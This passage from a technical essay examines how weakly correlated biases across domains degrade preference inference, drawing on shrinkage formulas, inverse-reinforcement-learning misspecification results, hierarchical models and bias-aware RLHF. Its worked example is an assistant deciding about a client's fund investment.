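More accurate predictions would not settle whether a choice reflects a mistake or a preference. Suppose a twin correctly predicts that a man will pay $40 for a warranty on a $200 coffee machine that has a 5% chance of breaking. The warranty is worth $10 on average. Like the household that would pay twice its expected loss for full insurance, he may have the odds wrong or may dislike the risk, and the prediction is the same either way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related criticism of Centaur, arguing that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour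 without cognition.

A model with readable parts would be more useful to an assistant. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system that uses a language model to write psychological theories as short computer programs. These programs predicted choices at least as well as Centaur. Such a program might contain a λ or an exaggerated probability, but the assistant would still need a further assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, to decide whether that number was a mistake.

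An assistant could also use the twin to predict what the man would do if he knew that only one machine in 20 breaks. If he would stop buying the warranty, his original choice probably rested on a false belief. But the twin would have to predict how this particular man responds to information, and Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers tend to be better informed and more rational than those of the people they represent. The twin might predict that he would give up the warranty when he would still want it.

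## What weak transfer costs in preference inference, and how methods can respond

A weak correlation between two domains still carries some information, but a system that carries a person's bias over unchanged from the first domain to the second can be less accurate than a system that assumes the population average.

### The error from a borrowed bias

Suppose people's biases have the same average, μ, and the same variance, σ², in the source and target domains, and that the two correlate at ρ. An assistant that assumes everyone has the average bias in the target domain makes an expected squared error of σ². If it instead measures someone's source bias S perfectly and uses it as the estimate of their target bias T, its error is

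E[(S − T)²] = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This error is less than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. At a ρ of 0.2 it is 1.6σ², which is 60% more than if we knew nothing about the person. People who are extreme in one domain tend to be less extreme in the other, and using the figure unchanged doesn't account for this.

Shrinkage corrects for weak transfer by using μ + w(S − μ), where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight is ρ, which leaves an error of σ²(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.2, the error is 0.96σ², so even a perfect measurement with the best weight removes only 4% of the error.

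Real measurements are noisy. If the source score has reliability r, its variance is σ²/r, and the formulas become

error if carried over unchanged = σ²(1 + 1/r − 2ρ)

best weight = ρr

error with the best weight = σ²(1 − ρ²r)

An unchanged score now has a lower error than the population average only if ρr is above 0.5. The table gives errors as multiples of σ², so the population average has an error of 1 in every row.

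| ρ | Reliability | Carried over unchanged | Best weight | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

Risk-taking tasks in the large surveys have an average reliability of 0.25. Even if ρ were 1, an unchanged score from one such task would be a worse predictor than the population average.

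More data on the source task reduces measurement noise. Averaging 16 independent measurements raises a reliability of 0.25 to 0.84. If ρ is 0.8, this cuts the error with the best weight from 0.84σ² to 0.46σ². If ρ is 0.2, it cuts the error only from 0.99σ² to 0.97σ², and further measurement cannot bring it below 0.96σ². Even a nearly exact estimate of the person's bias in the source domain would leave most of their bias in the target domain unexplained.

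The source and target averages may also differ. If the target average is δ higher and the system ignores this, its error rises by δ², whatever weight it uses. In the meta-analysis by Cheung and colleagues, the average β for present bias was 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, so δ² is 0.19², or 0.036. If people's true β for those other rewards had a standard deviation of 0.15, σ² would be 0.0225, so ignoring the shift would add more error than knowing nothing about the individual. The shift is also easier to correct, because a sample of other people is enough to estimate the target average.

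### From a wrong bias to a wrong goal

In a single choice, a small error in the estimated bias usually leads to a small error in the inferred goal. If a woman is barely willing to accept an even chance of winning some amount or losing $1,000, that amount is $1,000 × λ, where λ is her degree of loss aversion. Mistaking a λ of 2 for 2.2 shifts the estimated amount by $200. Researchers disagree about whether errors stay this small when a person plans several steps ahead.

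Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were mostly optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured how wrong a model of a person is by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is 1, for example, if someone always takes an action that the model gives a 37% chance.

Hong and colleagues first show that, however small the divergence between the model and actual behavior, one can invent a person for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, people choose a number between 0 and 1, and a goal θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. An observer who sees someone choose 0.9 infers a θ near 1. But suppose people with a θ near 0 have a quirk that makes them a billion times likelier than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still hardly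 ever choose from it, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet the observed choice fell in the interval, so the person's θ is probably near 0. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the quirk has to coincide with exactly the choices the observer saw.

Their second result rules these cases out by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the divergence, where c measures how sharply the person's choices distinguish one goal from another. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

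However, the guarantee can be very loose. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the discount factor (the weight on a reward one step later). With four actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.8 for 0.9 gives a bound of 40. Mistaking 0.98 for 0.99, an error a tenth as large, gives a bound of 400.

The experiments are more reassuring, since error in the inferred reward grew only gradually as simulated players in gridworlds and Lunar Lander became more biased. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a network to imitate them, and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player. Models closer to the imitation inferred more accurately where the people were trying to land. This was a favourable test, because the goal was a single number and each change moved the assumed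 model directly towards the players' actual behaviour. A bias model learned in another domain could be wrong in a different direction.

### When small errors become large

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank every way of behaving. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that a system cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or the odds the person plans with.

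They explain the result with a small example, to which one can add numbers. A woman can go from A to C directly or through B. Her discount factor is 0.90 per step, and passing through B costs her 5 points. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could explain her behaviour by a reward of −5 for reaching B and nothing for leaving it. It could explain her behaviour equally well by a reward of 905 for reaching B and −1,000 for leaving it, since

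905 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −5

With her real discount factor, the second explanation gives 905 − 0.90 × 1,000 = +5. A system that adopted that explanation and later learned her real discount factor would therefore send her through B.

Few people would attribute such extreme rewards to her, and a system that favored small rewards would correctly pick −5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that restricting the possible reward functions might help as long as the true one remains among them. But a designer cannot simply exclude large benefits and drawbacks that nearly cancel, because decisions such as buying a home or taking a degree involve them.

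The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's theorem depends on. Skalse and Abate argue that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also show that an error in β, the measure of noise in Boltzmann rationality, does not change the ranking, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all choices the same. So a system can misjudge how noisy someone is and still get the ranking right, provided the noise is equally strong everywhere. Impatience and misjudged odds are closer to the biases that would be useful to transfer between domains, and for those a system needs good information about which goals are plausible.

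Chan and colleagues showed in simulations that getting the kind of bias wrong tends to do more harm than getting its size wrong. In one gridworld, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is out of view. An observer who assumes the person's errors are random concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

Even if a model of someone's bias transfers perfectly to a new domain, it may not be enough to infer their goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount hyperbolically, and so may join a gym intending to exercise but go home once they are there. An observer must decide whether to respect the original intention or the later choice. Skalse and Abate also proved that, in general, the behaviour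 of such people does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

Some errors do cause a predictable loss. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) analysed an observer who watches an expert in several environments and infers a reward for use in others. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the learned reward works about as well as the expert does, and further demonstrations do not remove the shortfall. If the observer only misjudges how noisy the expert's choices are, the maximum loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is a quarter as large for a 10% mismatch as for a 20% one. But the proof assumes that one mistaken goal explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, so it does not cover errors that change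 between environments.

### Learning how much to borrow

A hierarchical model treats each person's biases in the two domains as a draw from a population. It estimates the population's averages, spread and correlation together with each person's biases, so the data determine how much to shrink each score. If the estimated correlation, ρ, is near zero, the model predicts the target domain's average.

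Learning ρ requires data on people whose biases have been measured in both domains, possibly many people. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and both measures have a reliability of 0.25. The scores will then correlate at only 0.05. With n people, the standard error of that correlation is about 1/√n, and correcting for measurement noise makes it four times as large. Estimating ρ with a standard error of 0.1 would therefore take about 1,600 people.

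An approximate ρ may be good enough, because shrinkage beats the average whenever the weight is less than twice the best weight. Above that, it does worse than the average. With a perfect source measure, a designer who assumed ρ was 0.8 when it was really 0.2 would get an error of 1.32σ². In a domain where nobody has measured the bias, the designer has to guess ρ from domains that seem similar.

Suppose an assistant's client has refused a fund that had even chances of gaining her $2,500 or losing her $1,000. She regards loss aversion as a mistake and wants help overcoming it. A loss-aversion coefficient λ above 2.5 would explain the refusal. But 20% of people, whatever their λ, have another reason to refuse, such as needing the money soon. If she has no such reason, investing is worth $750 to her on average. If she has one, investing does her $1,500 of harm. The assistant should therefore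 invest only if the chance that she has another reason is below one third.

The client had a λ of 3 in a long game played for points, where noise was negligible. In both domains, λ is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and ρ is 0.2.

An assistant that carries the 3 over unchanged treats the refusal as fully explained, and so not as evidence of another reason. It therefore leaves the chance at 20% and invests, expecting to gain her $300.

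A hierarchical model estimates her λ for investments at 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so there is a 35% chance that it is above 2.5. Of people like her, 35% would refuse because of loss aversion and another 13% only for some other reason, for a total of 48%. The 20% who have another reason all refuse, so the chance that she is one of them is 0.20 / 0.48, or 42%. On these figures, investing would cost her $186 on average, so the assistant should not invest her money.

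### Measuring the bias again

A system could estimate a bias separately in each domain from choices where the goal is clear, rather than reuse an estimate from another domain. For example, if two health plans have the same cover and one costs more, choosing the more expensive one is a mistake whatever the person's health.

Even a poor measure can be quite useful if it comes from the right domain. A measure with reliability r leaves an error variance of σ²(1 − r), while a perfect measurement from another domain leaves σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two domains. A short task with a reliability of 0.25 is therefore as useful as a perfect measurement from another domain when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.2, the task needs a reliability of only 0.04 to be as useful.

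Such choices are hard to find, because few decisions about pensions or medical treatment have an answer that is right for everyone. The ones that do may be unusually easy, so a person who avoids an obviously overpriced plan may still misjudge the odds when comparing two reasonable plans.

An observer may also mistake missing information for a bias. A doctor who withholds a standard drug can look careless in the records if nobody wrote down how frail the patient seemed. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) propose checking for this by finding the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small and plausible change is enough, a system should be cautious about recording an error.

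Errors may also shrink as people gain experience, making earlier estimates outdated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a person's average loss per decision falls to zero over time, an observer who copies the person's most recent choice will, in the long run, find the best option. But the observer cannot in general recover how much each option is worth. Someone who has settled on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies to westerns, which matters when no thrillers are available. If the person's choices instead converge to a Boltzmann pattern, the occasional choices of worse options do reveal the options' relative values.

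### Biases that depend on context

A system could also let the bias vary within a domain and learn what makes it vary. Two papers from 2026 try this in very different settings.

Developers of language models train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with a single β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own:

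β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

D is the probability, as estimated by another language model serving as judge, that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The settings c and k determine where β starts to fall and how sharply. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9, so the system almost ignores choices that look biased.

A test of the method used questions about 29 biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time, because it learned what the majority preferred. With a varying β, it was correct 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. To outweigh three biased labels, one correct label needs more than three times the β of each biased label, and a judge that recognises the bias can easily assign β values that far apart.

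The method's gains depended on how well the judge identified each bias. For the 21 biases it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also gave the judge 20 labelled examples of each bias, to reverse its scores where it was consistently wrong. Slight evidence suggests that the training carries over. A model trained on a smaller set of questions correctly answered 44.3% of 100 anchoring questions from the larger set, compared with 37.7% without training.

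All of these questions had a better answer for the judge to recognise. But if someone refuses a risky pension fund, the judge would have to decide whether the refusal is a mistake, which is the question the system was meant to answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Lowering β also only discards evidence, which stops a biased choice from misleading the system but does not reveal what the person wanted.

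Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model people as looking different distances ahead in different situations. They train several planners that share one reward function but differ in foresight, then learn which planners best match people in each situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers' actions, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes full foresight.

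The more realistic planner had much less effect on the inferred goals. The rewards inferred by the two methods correlated at 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far from the agreement between two runs of the same method. These correlations do not establish that either method inferred the right reward.

The results on impulsiveness illustrate how the same trait could produce different biases in different domains. Near other vehicles, pedestrians generally shifted towards shorter foresight and drivers towards longer foresight, and more impulsive people in both groups tended to shift further in their group's direction. A system that learned from the road-crossing task that impulsive people look less far ahead near cars would predict the wrong direction for drivers, but one that learned that impulsive people react more strongly might predict both groups correctly. This evidence is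 only suggestive, because the pedestrian result was not statistically significant, different people did the two tasks, and the shift for drivers was poorly reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the model.

### Asking when the models disagree

Even without knowing ρ, a system can keep several possible accounts of someone's bias, work out what each implies for the decision at hand, and ask the person when those implications differ.

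The assistant considering the fund could keep two models. In one, the client's λ of 3 carries over fully from the game to her investments, so the chance that she has another reason is 20% and investing is best. In the other, her choices in the game are no evidence about her investments, so the assistant uses the distribution of λ in the general population, where 27% of people are above 2.5. The chance that she has another reason rises to 48%, and leaving her money alone is best. Since the best action depends on which model is right, the assistant asks whether she will need the money soon or has some other objection to the fund.

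Suppose the question takes $20 worth of her time and she always answers correctly. Using the hierarchical model's figure of 42%, asking gains $418 on average, leaving her money alone gains nothing, and investing without asking loses $186. If her answer were right only 80% of the time, asking would still gain about $206. If the fund had offered a gain of $5,000, a λ of 3 could not have explained her refusal, and practically nobody has a λ above 5. Under both models, the best choice would then have been to leave her money alone without asking.

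Agreement between the models is reassuring only if they don't share a mistake. If she had refused the $5,000 fund because she misread its fees, both models would wrongly imply that she had a good reason. The assistant could include a model in which she misunderstood the offer, but it cannot list every possible misunderstanding. Her answers may also depend on how it words its questions, as people's answers do in studies of framing. It would probably learn more by asking when she needs the money than how much she minds losses.

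An assistant should ask such questions only when the answer could change what it does, because nobody wants to answer them all day. Villin and colleagues address the related problem of choosing the environments in which to watch an expert. Their system picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In tests with 100 random mazes, a version that did this from the start learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a system that took the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, because aimless wandering there showed that the expert valued all the other squares equally. However, the experts were simulated and followed the noise model that the system assumed. A person who behaves differently from one maze to the next would undermine the method, since it attributes all such differences to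 the maze.
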